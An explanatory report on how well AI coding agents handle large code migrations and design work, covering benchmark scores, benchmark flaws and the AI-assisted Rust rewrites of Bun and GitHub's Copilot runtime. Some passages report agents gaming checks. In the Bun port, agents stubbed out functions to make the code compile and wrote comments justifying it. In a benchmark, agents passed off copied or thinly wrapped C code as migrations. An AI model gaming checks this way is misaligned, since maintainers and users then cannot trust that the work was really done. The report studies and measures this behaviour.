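# AI on large codebase changes and design work: current limits and the pace of improvement

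## What large code changes and design work involve, and how AI is tested on them

An AI coding agent is a large language model that repeatedly reads and edits a software project's files and runs commands until it treats the task as done. The best-known tests of these agents consist of small repairs. Engineers now also use agents for changes that touch hundreds or thousands of files, and product teams use them for work that designers used to do, such as laying out an app's screens or turning a drawing of an interface into working code. People disagree about how well agents do this larger and more visual work, partly because they measure it in different ways.

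### One small fix, step by step

A software project is stored in a repository, which holds all of its code and files along with each file's revision history, according to GitHub's *Repositories documentation*. One example is the repository for Django, a popular framework for building websites in the programming language Python. Suppose a user reports that Django accepts usernames that end in an invisible line break. This happens because Django compares each username with a pattern ending in a dollar sign, which in Python matches the end of a text but also the spot just before a final line break. The repair, reprinted in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), changes two lines in one file to replace the dollar sign with a marker that matches only the true end.

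An agent starts on this report without having seen the code. A program called a harness (some researchers say "scaffold") connects the model to the repository and gives it tools, instructions and limits. In the plain harness of Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the model receives the report, a few tools for running commands and editing files, and a limit on tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The model chooses an action, the harness carries it out and returns the output, and the cycle repeats. For the username bug, the agent might search the repository for "UsernameValidator", open the file that turns up, edit the two lines, run the project's tests and stop.

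In ordinary work the agent or its user would then open a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the project. According to GitHub's *Pull requests*, reviewers can see the discussion, the history of the change and the results of automated checks. Those checks usually include the test suite, a set of small programs that each run part of the code and compare the result with what its developers expect. A maintainer, someone responsible for the project, reads all this and merges the change, asks for corrections or rejects it.

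A benchmark normally has no maintainer, so it relies on tests that the agent cannot see. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) sorts these tests into two groups. Tests in the first group fail before the repair and must pass after it. In this case, such a test would submit a username with a trailing line break and check that it is refused. Tests in the second group pass before the repair and must still pass after it, which guards against a repair that breaks something else. The agent gets credit only if every test in both groups passes.

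A score therefore measures a model and its harness together. In the same OpenAI post, GPT-4 scored from 2.7% to 28.3% on one set of tasks, depending on the harness. Models have since become less sensitive to the choice of harness, but *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, June 2025) still cites a custom harness that raised Claude 3.7's score from 62.3% to 70.2%.

### What grows with the size of a change

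The username repair is about as small as a change gets. A function called `get_user` illustrates what happens as changes grow. Other parts of a program call it with a name to fetch an account. The function's name, inputs and result make up its interface.

If a programmer rewrites only the inside of a function such as `get_user` to make it faster, no other code has to change, and a few tests can show whether the new version works. Renaming a helper function that only one module uses (a module is a file or small group of files with one job) takes more care, but all the relevant code still fits on a few screens.

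Renaming the function `get_user` to `find_account`, and making it take an account number instead of a name, requires changing every file that calls it. A search for the old name will not find every caller, because some programs assemble function names while running and others keep them in configuration files. Some callers have only a name and must get the account number from somewhere else, so the edit is not mechanical. Tests and documentation that mention the old function also need updating. Scale AI's *SWE Atlas is Complete*, which presents a set of coding tests, classifies such tasks as "interface evolution", and its conditions for success include removing stale code and maintaining documentation.

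A large code change can require little typing, because the work is mostly in finding every place that needs to change and keeping the program's behaviour the same. *SWE-Bench ProMax* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of large restructuring jobs, gives an example from F Prime, NASA's framework for flight software. Its developers moved the code from one large shared header file to a new entry point. They touched 244 files, adding 591 lines and removing 514, an average of between four and five changed lines per file.

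A rough calculation shows why a large code change is hard to get completely right. Suppose an agent handles each file correctly 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent. Over 244 files, the chance of no mistakes is 0.99 to the power of 244, or about 9%. If a compiler or a test exposes nine out of ten mistakes and the agent fixes each of those, the chance rises to about 78%. Real mistakes cluster, so neither number is a prediction for an actual project, but the gap between them gives a fair idea of how much a large change depends on checking.

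A migration, such as a move to another programming language, changes almost everything in a program. Functions and all their callers are replaced together, and tests written in the old language may have to be ported too, so the team has to work out what will count as evidence that the new program behaves like the old one. No reviewer can read several hundred thousand changed lines in one sitting. GitHub's *Pull requests documentation* suggests splitting large changes into a chain of smaller pull requests that depend on one another, but this helps only if the half-migrated program still runs.

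### SWE-bench and its limits

Most published claims about coding agents in the past three years have relied on the *SWE-bench* family of tests. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from about 90,000 pull requests in 12 popular Python projects, keeping the 2,294 that resolved a reported issue, came with tests and made at least one failing test pass. The model receives the issue text and the repository as it was before the fix. The repositories average 438,000 lines of code, and the human fixes average 32.8 lines in 1.7 files.

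The first results, in 2023, were very poor. A search program selected some files from the repository, and the model wrote its fix in one attempt without exploring the repository itself. Claude 2 did best, solving 1.96% of the tasks. When it was given exactly the files that the human fix had changed, it solved only 4.8%.

Some of the tasks were also unfair. In 2024 OpenAI paid 93 software developers to screen 1,699 of them, discarded those with vague descriptions or unsuitable tests, and published 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o scored 16% on the original set and 33.2% on the new one, so comparing scores across the two sets overstates progress. Scores on Verified alone have still risen steeply. The table's June 2026 figure comes from R&D World (2026), and its July figure comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.

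| Reported | Model | Test set | Tasks solved | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Claude 2 | SWE-bench | 1.96% | Jimenez and colleagues |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | SWE-bench | 16% | OpenAI |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | SWE-bench Verified | 33.2% | OpenAI |
| February 2026 | Best published result | SWE-bench Verified | 80.9% | OpenAI |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | SWE-bench Verified | 95.5% | R&D World |
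| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | SWE-bench Verified | 96.0% | Anthropic |

OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026 for two reasons, one of which was faulty tests. Its engineers audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious defects in 59.4% of them. In one task, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another, the tests cover three bugs but the description covers only one.

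The other reason was contamination, meaning that the answers were in the models' training data. Given only the identification number of the username repair task, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the description and the exact code change. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 recalled other repairs in similar detail. Partial memorization also helps. One Django task is very hard to solve without guessing that a new parameter must be called `edit_only`, and GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from Django's release notes in its written reasoning.

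Retellings often miss that the 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, not to all 500. The audit still found about 82 defective tasks, or 16% of the whole set, well above the 5% to 10% that Brand and Denain had estimated in 2025. Claude Opus 5's score of 96.0% means it failed about 20 tasks, so if Anthropic ran the set as published, the model passed at least 60 that OpenAI's reviewers considered extremely difficult or impossible to pass. It may have memorised answers or become good at guessing what a project's developers would have done, or the reviewers may have been too pessimistic. *Section 6*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Mythos Preview still showed gains at every threshold when the company filtered out tasks with signs of memorised answers. That is decent evidence that the progress is real, though such a filter might miss a remembered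 parameter name, and it doesn't address the faulty tests.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set with larger changes, as the replacement. The best score on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of those tasks were also broken, and withdrew its recommendation.

Even with perfect tests and no leaked answers, SWE-bench Verified would provide little evidence of how well AI handles large changes. Shi and colleagues count 86% of its tasks as changes to a single file. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the average human repair in its sample changed about 17 lines. The developers who screened the tasks thought an experienced engineer would need under an hour for roughly nine in ten of them. Nearly half the tasks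 come from Django. Someone has also already found and described each problem and decided that it deserves fixing. Brand and Denain judged in 2025 that a near-perfect score would be strong evidence that models can fix small to medium issues in Python projects unaided. That seems right, and agents' scores are now about that high. But a test made mostly of one-file repairs provides almost no evidence of whether agents can find all 244 files.

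### Three kinds of design work, and how people score them

"Design" covers jobs that have little in common. In design-to-code, the agent receives a picture of a finished interface, or a file from a design tool such as Figma, and builds the working page using the layout and colours someone else has chosen. When it designs an interface from a written brief, the agent has to make those choices itself. Given a sentence or two about a booking app for a small clinic with elderly patients, for example, it has to work out which screens the app needs, what goes on each and how a patient moves between them. It may deliver code, or an editable file that a human designer can develop further. Graphic design, such as logos and posters, often involves no working software. A logo has to be legible at the size of a browser tab icon and look different from competitors' logos, and a poster needs correct lettering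 and a layout that draws the eye to the right line first.

Design-to-code is the easiest of these to score, because the original design serves as a reference. Guo, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, had agents build ten web applications, among them a job board, a chat service and a music player. Annotators first went through all 128 pages of the original designs by hand and marked 3,253 buttons, links, menus and other controls. For each critical control *i*, the scoring program gives a mark between 0 and 1 for location, *L*, and another for behaviour, *B*. The total is the average of their products over all *N* such controls:

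S = (1/N) × Σ LᵢBᵢ

The two marks are multiplied, so a search box in exactly the right place that does nothing when clicked scores zero. The researchers measure overall resemblance separately with CLIP, a model that turns images into lists of numbers so a program can compute how similar two images are.

The agents' ranking in this test depends on whether they are scored on visual resemblance or on how the interface behaves when used. Of the four agents, GPT-5.5 scored highest on resemblance (0.853) and lowest on behaviour (0.283). Claude Opus scored highest on behaviour (0.336) but only 0.764 on resemblance.

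Comparing an agent's work with a reference is no longer a reliable test once the agent is free to design. When Guo and colleagues gave agents only a written description, the average location score was 0.489, compared with 0.577 for agents that had screenshots and a prescribed set of programming tools. Part of that gap may not reflect worse work, because an agent that hasn't seen the reference may put the search box on the left instead of the right and still make a good page.

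For open briefs, testers tend to use a rubric, a written list of criteria that a person or another model applies one by one, such as whether every screen has a way back, whether the text is readable against its background, and whether the buttons share one style. Rubrics are also used for code. Cognition's FrontierCode, as Anthropic's system card describes it, combines tests that a change must pass with weighted marks for its quality. A rubric shows where a piece of work fell short, but the scores depend on the person or model applying it. In a benchmark of research reports that Anthropic also ran, changing the judging model can move scores by 10 to 25 points without changing the ranking of the systems. Some qualities are also hard to list as criteria, so a poster can meet every criterion and still be dull.

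Pairwise comparison does not require a list of criteria. People see two designs made for the same brief and pick the one they prefer. A program then uses thousands of these choices to compute a rating for each model, usually an Elo rating like those used in chess. This captures taste as well as any other method, and it suits logos and posters, which have no reference design to be compared with. But the ratings are only relative, so the best of six models may still produce work that no client would pay for. Voters who glance at two pictures will also not discover that a menu fails to open or that a file cannot be edited.

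### The disagreement

Optimists about large code changes cite finished projects in which agents translated programs of hundreds of thousands of lines into another language. Engineers directed the agents, and there was an existing program or test suite to check the work against. Sceptics cite tests in which the agent works alone and has to get everything right, such as the restructuring tasks of Shi and colleagues, where the best model completed 41.2%. The dispute over design is similar. Agents now produce editable interfaces with many screens, but reviewers who look closely still find misplaced elements, controls that don't work and designs that look somewhat alike.

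Both camps can be right about their own evidence, since a supervised port and an unsupervised test measure different things. They disagree about how far each result generalizes, and in particular about whether a change can be trusted without a complete test suite, whether agents pick the change a maintainer would have wanted, whether a model can detect flaws in its own layouts, and whether weaknesses found in a test are still there months later.

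## The case that agents can already rewrite whole codebases

In 2026 two engineers finished rewrites that they say their teams would not have attempted before. Jarred Sumner moved Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, to a new programming language in 11 days. Stephen Toub of Microsoft did the same for the program behind GitHub's Copilot agent in about three and a half months. Coding agents wrote most of the new code in both projects. Optimists cite these rewrites because they are large, well described and in daily use.

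### Why Bun changed languages

Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and it also installs packages, runs tests and bundles code for websites. Sumner wrote the first version alone in a year, using Zig, a language in which programmers reserve and release memory by hand. JavaScript releases memory automatically, and combining the two systems repeatedly led to code that used memory after releasing it, released it twice or never released it. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) lists 13 such leaks and crashes that his team fixed in a single release.

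The compiler for Rust, a rival language, rejects most code that contains these mistakes. But Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and Sumner thought a rewrite by hand would take three engineers who knew the code about a year, with all other work on hold, so his team would never have done it. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, which gave him early access to the model Claude Fable 5. He set aside a week to see whether it could do the rewrite, though he did not expect it to succeed.

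### How 64 agents translated 1,448 files

Sumner decided at the start that the agents would translate everything at once, because a half-converted program needs a lot of temporary code to connect the Zig and Rust parts. The Rust would also follow the Zig file by file, with improvements left for later, so that people who knew the old code would recognise the new.

He then spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a porting guide. A second document covered a harder problem, the lifetime of each piece of data, meaning how long it stays in use. Rust's compiler needs this information, and Zig code usually leaves it unstated. Agents traced how the program used every field of every data structure and proposed a lifetime for each, and two more agents looked for faults in each proposal. Sumner read over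 the results himself.

Before the full run, he tried the method on three files. One agent translated them by following the guide, another translated them as a senior Rust engineer would, and a third compared the two versions and wrote new rules (Anthropic, 2026, *How Anthropic runs large-scale code migrations with Claude Code*). The trial exposed two serious problems that would otherwise have spread through the whole codebase.

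About two minutes into the full run, the agents started interfering with one another's work. They shared a folder, and one ran a Git command that sets aside every unsaved change in it, while another ran one that discards such changes. Sumner banned all Git commands except those that save one specific file. He also banned the Rust compiler, because it takes minutes to run on a project this size. He then split the work across four copies of the repository, with 16 agents in each. For every file, one agent wrote the translation, two looked for bugs in it and another applied the corrections. At their peak, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute.

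The reviewing agents received only the change, not the first agent's reasoning, and were instructed to assume that it was wrong. One of them caught a mistake that had compiled without an error, in the code that closes a pipe, a channel between two running programs. The new code passed the pipe to a C library that finishes closing it a moment later, but Rust automatically frees the pipe's memory as soon as that block of code ends. The library would therefore have used freed memory and then freed it again.

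When the translation was complete, none of it worked. Even at 99% accuracy per file, the chance of getting all 1,448 files right would have been about one in two million. Most of the remaining days were spent having machines find the mistakes. The Zig code was a single unit, but Sumner wanted the Rust version split into about 100 smaller units, called crates, which cannot have circular dependencies. Removing those dependencies revealed about 16,000 compiler errors. A script sorted the errors by file, and the agents worked through the list.

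Some agents took the instruction to get everything compiling too literally. They replaced troublesome functions with empty stubs and wrote long comments to justify the workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the behaviour stopped within a few hours. He handled most problems this way, by changing the instructions and letting the agents redo the work. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, kiriz's study of the project's public history, describes another part of the setup, a background process that ran the compiler's checks and logged the errors for all the agents to read.

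The agents next got the program to start, then got its commands working one at a time, and then started on the test suite. Some of the tests start about 10,000 processes or write gigabytes to disk, and the machine crashed several times even after Sumner had put limits on them. On the servers that run Bun's tests automatically, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. The Linux version passed all the tests a day and a half later.

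### What Bun's tests caught and what they missed

Bun's developers had written its test suite in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so the tests use Bun from the outside and could be used to check both the Zig and the Rust versions. On one version of Linux, the suite ran 60,624 tests containing 1,386,826 checks. The old and new code never ran together in one program, so this shared suite was the main way to compare them. Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, tried the program by hand and merged the Rust version on 14 May.

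Nobody read all of the roughly one million lines that the merge added. Sumner compared much of the Rust with the Zig side by side. He also checked the review process itself, checking that the reviewing agents were catching real differences and enforcing the two guides.

By July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, where something that used to work had broken, and his team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, Zig's `assert` always runs the code inside its brackets, but Rust's `debug_assert!` and everything inside it are left out of the version shipped to users. One translated line had a necessary step inside those brackets, so live reloading of web pages broke for some users but worked in the developers' own builds.

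Another regression is harder to excuse because the faulty line was labelled as unfinished. An agent had set a size to 64 where the Zig code used 2,048, and had added a comment saying the number was a placeholder until a later phase. The real value was never filled in, and two reviewing agents and more than a million checks missed the error. As a result, Bun could handle only 270,272 long file names instead of 8.4 million, and real projects reached the limit.

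Still, 19 known regressions in about 780,000 lines of Rust, or one per 41,000 lines, is a very good result for a rewrite this large. The new version also fixes 128 bugs that users can reproduce in the old one. In a test that built the same project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6,745 MB to 609 MB. Some of those gains came from work done after the port. The compiler also cannot fully protect the 4% of the code in blocks marked "unsafe", mostly where Rust interacts with C or C++.

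Anthropic began shipping the Rust version in Claude Code, its coding agent, on 17 June. In July, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) searched his own copy and found Bun 1.4.0 and the names of 563 Rust source files. The latest official release of Bun was still 1.3.14, the last one in Zig. His findings confirm that the port was running on a very large number of computers. But Claude Code uses only some of Bun's features, and outside it the Rust version was still available only as a preview, so the count of 19 came from less varied use than a full release would bring.

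### How GitHub replaced a program while people were using it

The Copilot runtime is the harness behind GitHub's command-line agent and Copilot in code editors such as VS Code. GitHub's team had written it in TypeScript, which needs a large supporting program called Node.js. They wanted a runtime that software in six languages could load directly, without Node.js, and Rust made that possible. Toub writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) that a rewrite of this size "wasn't affordable before agents".

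Toub replaced one component at a time in the main version of the code, because his colleagues were still adding features to the runtime and a replacement switched on all at once would have had to keep catching up with their changes. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports 128 pull requests over about 14.5 weeks, which works out to roughly 6,000 lines of new Rust in each. The old TypeScript and the new Rust called each other through N-API, an interface that connects Node.js programs to compiled code. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026), the team shipped 135 releases during the rewrite, or nearly two per working day.

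Each of Toub's agent sessions had its own working folder and its own branch, a separate line of changes that a developer can merge later. This kept agents from wiping out one another's unsaved work, which had been Sumner's first problem. A session could also start other sessions. *Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026) describes 15 child sessions that worked on separate branches to port the component that coordinates sessions.

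The team already had end-to-end tests, which run the whole program roughly as a user would, and ran them against the replacement code throughout. Each pull request replaced a single component, so a new failure usually pointed to a small part of the program. Sumner's agents, in contrast, began with 972 failing files and could not assume that any part worked. The team also released often, so each new piece reached users while its author still remembered it.

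GitHub promoted the project as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, says this is true only in a narrow sense. Toub drove the port, but colleagues reviewed the work and built the bindings, the thin layers through which other languages call the runtime. No person read all 800,000 lines. In GitHub's own benchmarks, the Rust runtime was 3 to 6 times faster than the old one when it ran as a separate program and 6 to 21 times faster when another program loaded it directly. In October, users still had to turn on direct loading themselves, so the feature that motivated the rewrite had probably been used the least.

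### Two ways to divide the work

| | Bun | Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | Zig to Rust | TypeScript to Rust |
| New code | About 780,000 lines | More than 800,000 lines |
| Time | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks |
| Arrangement of agents | 64 at once, in four shared folders | One folder and branch per session |
| Change to the new code | One merge | 128 pull requests |
| Bill for tokens | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |
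| Cost per thousand new lines | About $210 | About $150 |
| Sources | Sumner | Engineer's Codex, InfoQ, Downie |

GitHub's bill of $120,000 for 800,000 lines comes to $150 per thousand lines. Bun's cost per line was about 40% higher, but the two programs differ in too many other ways to attribute the extra cost to haste.

Sumner's method suits a program whose files can be translated one for one and whose owner can accept having nothing working until near the end. Toub's takes longer and needs temporary connections between old and new code, but the product keeps working and the team can stop at any point. Both men put their effort into instructions and checks, and Anthropic recommends the same to its customers. When the agents reviewing the code keep finding the same mistake, it advises customers to add a sentence to the rulebook and regenerate the affected files, and to leave individual errors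 to the agents.

Mike Krieger, who co-leads the company's Labs group, used a third method for a program he wanted to redesign as well as translate. He ran the whole migration from Python to TypeScript, revised the rules based on the result, threw the code away and started again. He kept only the third version, which came to 165,000 lines. He had no test suite, so Claude wrote a script that ran the old and new programs through seven realistic scenarios and compared their output. Claude then designed more tests and ran them on four successive nights, fixing what broke. Anthropic describes the port as a weekend's work, but that evidently excludes some of the testing.

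Asking an agent to port everything in one go works much less well. The programmer vjeux, who used Claude to port a Pokémon codebase to Rust, began with a simple prompt asking for a line-by-line translation. Claude produced thousands of lines that compiled, but it had defined a Pokémon's "move" differently in two files, and the parts failed when he put them together.

### Why cheap rewriting overturns an old rule

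In April 2000 the programmer Joel Spolsky called rewriting from scratch the worst strategic mistake a software company can make, and gave the browser maker Netscape as his example. Programmers have repeated his warning since. A rewrite used to take years, during which customers got nothing new, and it threw away many small fixes whose reasons nobody had written down.

The costs have fallen sharply. Anthropic puts the old price of a million-line migration at $3 million to $4 million over four years, which is at least 20 times GitHub's token bill per line. That comparison overstates the saving because it leaves out the cost of the engineers who direct the agents. Sumner estimates that the work would have taken three engineers a year. At an assumed $250,000 each, they would have cost $750,000, about four and a half times what the tokens cost. The saving in time is larger. Eleven days is about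 a thirtieth of the year Sumner estimated, and Toub spent only about three weeks of his own time on a job that he thinks would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

Most of the money went on work other than writing the final code. Sumner's agents produced 690 million tokens of output, or nearly 900 for every line of Rust in the finished program, though a line of code takes perhaps ten or fifteen. The rest went on planning, reviewing, correcting and writing code that other agents later replaced. The agents also read about 113 tokens for each one they wrote. Agents can now rewrite a codebase cheaply largely because the price of this sort of checking has fallen.

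Failed rewrites also cost less than they used to. When rewrites were done by hand, a team could spend years on one and end up with a program that did 90% of what the original did. Now, according to Anthropic, the worst outcome is that "you delete the branch and try again". If half of all attempts like Sumner's failed, each success would cost about $330,000 in tokens, still less than half the assumed cost of doing it by hand. These savings depend on the team noticing a failure before its customers do, because a port that passes its tests but is subtly wrong may cost far more than the tokens.

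Spolsky's worry about lost knowledge applies less to a faithful port than to a fresh design. Sumner's agents copied the old logic so closely that they carried over an off-by-one error from the Zig code, so they would have carried over most of the undocumented fixes too. Krieger's redesign was more likely to lose such fixes, and Engineer's Codex warns that agents tend to miss this kind of hidden behaviour.

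Teams can therefore justify rewrites for much smaller reasons. Krieger's reason was that each release meant waiting about 30 minutes, because packaging the Python program took eight minutes for each type of computer. The TypeScript version takes two seconds. Mitchell Hashimoto, a well-known developer whom Willison quotes, concluded from the Bun port that programming languages no longer lock a project in, and that Bun could move to almost any other language "in roughly a week or two". That is plausible for Bun because it has a million language-independent checks, but few projects have anything similar.

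### How far these successes generalise

Engineers write mostly about the migrations that worked. Anthropic reports that its developers migrated ten code packages in a month, but doesn't say how many attempts they abandoned. Failures are especially likely to go unreported when little work is lost, since a team that deletes a branch after three days has little reason to tell anyone. The published cases show that agents can do this work under good conditions, but not how often they succeed.

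The companies involved also have a commercial interest in the results. Anthropic owns Bun and sells Claude, while Microsoft owns GitHub, which sells Copilot. Other prominent examples come from the same two companies. *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (2026) is Microsoft's account of moving another live product from Python to Rust, and Smith's *Anthropic's Rust Rewrite Shows Where the Real Work in AI-Driven Migrations Lives* (2026) covers Anthropic's migration of its Messages API. Sumner had a pre-release model, and his $165,000 is the list price of tokens that his employer produces. Gergely Orosz reports in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that US export controls had made that model unavailable when he met Sumner, so outsiders could not have repeated the work with it then.

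Even so, the commercial interest is a weak reason to dismiss the Bun result. The code and its history are public, and Techzine's *Bun switches from Zig to Rust with Claude's help* reports strong criticism from Zig programmers, who had a motive to look for faults. Other projects have had similar results. In February the developers of Ladybird, an independent web browser, used Claude Code and Codex to port parts of its JavaScript engine, requiring byte-for-byte identical output from the old and new versions. In their account, quoted by Willison, the port produced about 25,000 lines of Rust in two weeks, with a person choosing what to port and steering the agents through hundreds of small prompts. Chacon's *Grit* describes a rewrite of Git, the version-control program, that passes the original's entire test suite.

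The need for expertise is a more serious limit. Sumner had built Bun and had once ported part of another program to Zig by hand. Toub is a Distinguished Engineer, one of Microsoft's most senior technical ranks. Sumner knew at once that an empty stub was no progress, and which properties of the old code the guide had to cover. Someone without that knowledge might have accepted the stubs because the program compiled. Written guides can pass on some of this skill, but so far the engineers who have done this work with AI could have led the rewrite without it.

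Both projects also had a working program to copy, which settled almost every question about what the new one should do. Paul Dix, in an essay that Willison quotes, thinks this objection understates the achievement. He argues that if people can build a way to verify the result and give proper direction, AI can keep refining a very complex program "until it just works". He is right that having a program to copy did not make the job easy, since the agents still had to work through 16,000 compiler errors and hundreds of failing test files. But his argument depends on the verification and direction, and people supplied both in these projects. The restructuring tasks of Shi and colleagues also start from a working program, and models working alone still fail most of them.

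## The case that agents rarely complete a whole-repository change alone

*SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, August 2026) tested eight models on migrating 20 real open-source projects, with 6 to 30 hours for each project and no human help. Only 28 of the 520 attempts (5.4%) passed all the researchers' checks. In smaller restructuring jobs, agents often change the main files but not others that depend on them.

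### A test that an untouched program cannot pass

The 20 projects include SQLite, a database engine found in most phones and web browsers, and the compression library zlib. In seven tasks, the agent must move a program to another language, such as from C to Rust. In another seven, it must replace the program's framework, the ready-made code around which the program is organised. Three tasks require moving the program to a different host environment, such as from an ordinary operating system to WebAssembly, a format that also runs in browsers. The other three require replacing the build tools, which turn source code into an installable package. Each agent gets the original repository, the tools for both the old and the new version, and written instructions, but has no internet access and cannot see the tests.

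In a bug-fix evaluation, at least one test fails until the agent changes the code, so an agent can't pass by doing nothing. A migration starts from a program that already passes its tests, so an agent that returned it unchanged would get full marks. Hong and colleagues therefore put every submission through three stages.

Grading begins with an audit of whether the migration happened at all. GPT-5.6 Sol reads the old and new code and answers five to ten questions, such as whether the build still compiles any C. It answers each question three times, and the majority answer counts. A submission is rejected if it fails any question.

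The next stage compares behaviour. The researchers ran the original programs on many inputs and recorded 130,118 results, and each new version has to reproduce every result recorded for its program. Finally, six coding agents get an hour each to look for a difference that those checks missed. An agent has to demonstrate any difference with a test that passes on the original and fails on the new version, and the failure has to recur three times.

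The score for one submission is

S = M × T × (0.4 + 0.6 × s/6)

M is 1 if the submission passes the audit and 0 otherwise. T is 1 if it passes every fixed check and 0 otherwise. s is the number of the six searching agents that find no difference. A migration that passes the audit and every fixed check, and in which four of the six agents find no difference, scores 0.4 + 0.6 × 4/6 = 0.8. If the same migration fails one fixed check, it scores 0. The researchers accept a migration only when all six agents find no difference.

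### Where the attempts failed

The researchers ran some models at several effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before it acts. They ran each of the 26 combinations of model and setting once on each task. The table shows Hong and colleagues' counts of attempts at each of the three stages.

| What changes | Attempts | Passed the audit | Also passed every check | Also survived all six agents | Mean score (of 100) |
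|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build tools | 78 | 63 | 34 | 6 | 31.4 |
| Host environment | 78 | 45 | 17 | 4 | 17.2 |
| Framework | 182 | 132 | 25 | 14 | 12.0 |
| Language | 182 | 100 | 12 | 4 | 5.6 |
| All | 520 | 340 | 88 | 28 | 13.4 |

The 5.4% average understates what the best agent could do, because it includes weak models and strong models run at very low effort. Claude Opus 5 produced 16 of the 28 accepted migrations. At its best effort setting, it completed 5 of the 20 tasks and scored 47.0, compared with 28.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 19.5 for Kimi K3. Its score is higher than its 25% completion rate because six more of its migrations passed every check and earned partial credit. Even these figures are rough. At the next higher effort setting, Opus 5 completed three tasks and scored 31.0, a drop that chance alone could easily produce in 20 attempts.

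On 13 of the 20 tasks, every combination failed, for a total of 338 failed attempts. Rerunning the same agents on those projects would probably have made little difference.

Agents' migrations were accepted at the same rate for build tools as for frameworks, 7.7%, even though build tools have the highest scores and agents mostly leave the program's own code alone in those tasks. Nine of the 14 framework successes come from one file-upload server of 803 lines. Among the language and framework tasks, where agents have to rewrite the program itself, the largest program they migrated successfully was go-yaml, a library of about 12,000 lines. Bun had more than 40 times as much code. Size doesn't fully explain the failures, since no agent produced an acceptable port of httpbin, which has only 2,455 lines.

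### Keeping the old program or breaking the new one

Nearly half of all attempts (252) completed the migration but produced a program that behaved differently from the original in at least one check. Another 30 produced a program that passed every behavior check but failed the audit, and 150 more failed both.

Some of the agents that failed only the audit had barely migrated anything. For example, they had copied the C code into a new file and changed the file's suffix, or written a thin layer of Rust that passed every call to the old C code. Either approach would pass any test of behaviour, however large. *XStack* (2026), a later test in which agents move machine-learning projects to a new framework and new hardware, prevents such shortcuts by banning the old framework, PyTorch, while the new program runs.

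The claim that all 30 "skipped" the migration is too harsh, because others among them had done a lot of work. Five of these ported cmark, a program that converts formatted text, from C to Rust and passed every fixed check. In one, Claude Opus 5 passed all 4,184 checks and seven of the eight audit questions. It failed the one about whether the Rust was a real implementation, because it had reproduced the C almost line for line in Rust's "unsafe" mode, where the compiler does not enforce the usual memory protections. That defeats the main purpose of moving to Rust, but an engineer might well accept such a port as a first step, since Sumner also began with a close copy.

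The audit is otherwise fairly reliable. Two researchers who had not worked on the test independently judged 156 of the submissions and agreed with the model on 140. The model was stricter in 14 of the 16 disagreements, and 12 of those 14 submissions would have failed the behavioural checks anyway. A more lenient audit would therefore have passed a few more submissions without changing the overall result.

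### The last 1%

Of the 340 attempts that passed the audit, 58% passed at least 99% of the fixed checks and 36% passed at least 99.9%, but only 26% passed all of them. Eighteen attempts across the whole test failed exactly one check.

Agents built on different models sometimes failed the same check. One task was to move Conduit, a demonstration blogging site, from the web framework Vue to its rival React. The original puts a "#" in its addresses, so a visitor who opens the home page ends up at "/#/". Agents using four different models each built a React version that stays at "/" and passed 21,768 of 21,769 checks. According to Hong and colleagues, the change breaks every bookmark and shared link to the site. In another task, five models packaged a Python cryptography library correctly except for its description, which they left empty. The library's page in Python's public package index would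 have been blank.

The six searching agents then found faults in 60 of the 88 migrations that had passed every check. One fault was in the WebAssembly version of SQLite. In one of its modes, SQLite keeps recent changes in a log file ending in "-wal", along with a second file ending in "-shm" that helps programs share the log. When a user switches that mode off, the original deletes both files, but the WebAssembly version deletes only the log.

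Many users would never notice a stray file, but a fault in the port of ChartMuseum, a server that stores software packages, could do more harm. One extra space in the header that describes an upload sent the upload to the wrong part of the program. Nobody had thought to test for this, since the original accepted the space because of a quirk in its old framework.

Successful searches took a median of 17 minutes. The two agents running Claude Opus 5 each found faults in more than half of the 88 migrations, while the other four each found faults in about a quarter or less. Without those two, the researchers would have accepted 46 migrations instead of 28. "Accepted" therefore means that these six agents found no faults in an hour, and better searchers would lower the count. The Bun port, which had 19 regressions, might well have failed this stage too.

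### 244 files, and the ones agents leave out

The tasks in *SWE-Bench ProMax* are less extreme than whole migrations. Each one reorganises part of a program but keeps its language and framework. Shi and colleagues selected 170 tasks, in seven languages, from 29,782 changes to public projects. The developers' own solutions edit 11.5 source files and 262 lines on average, but a few very large tasks raise that average, and only 30% of the tasks involve more than ten files. Experts rewrote every task description to state exactly what has to change, and removed tests for requirements the description did not mention.

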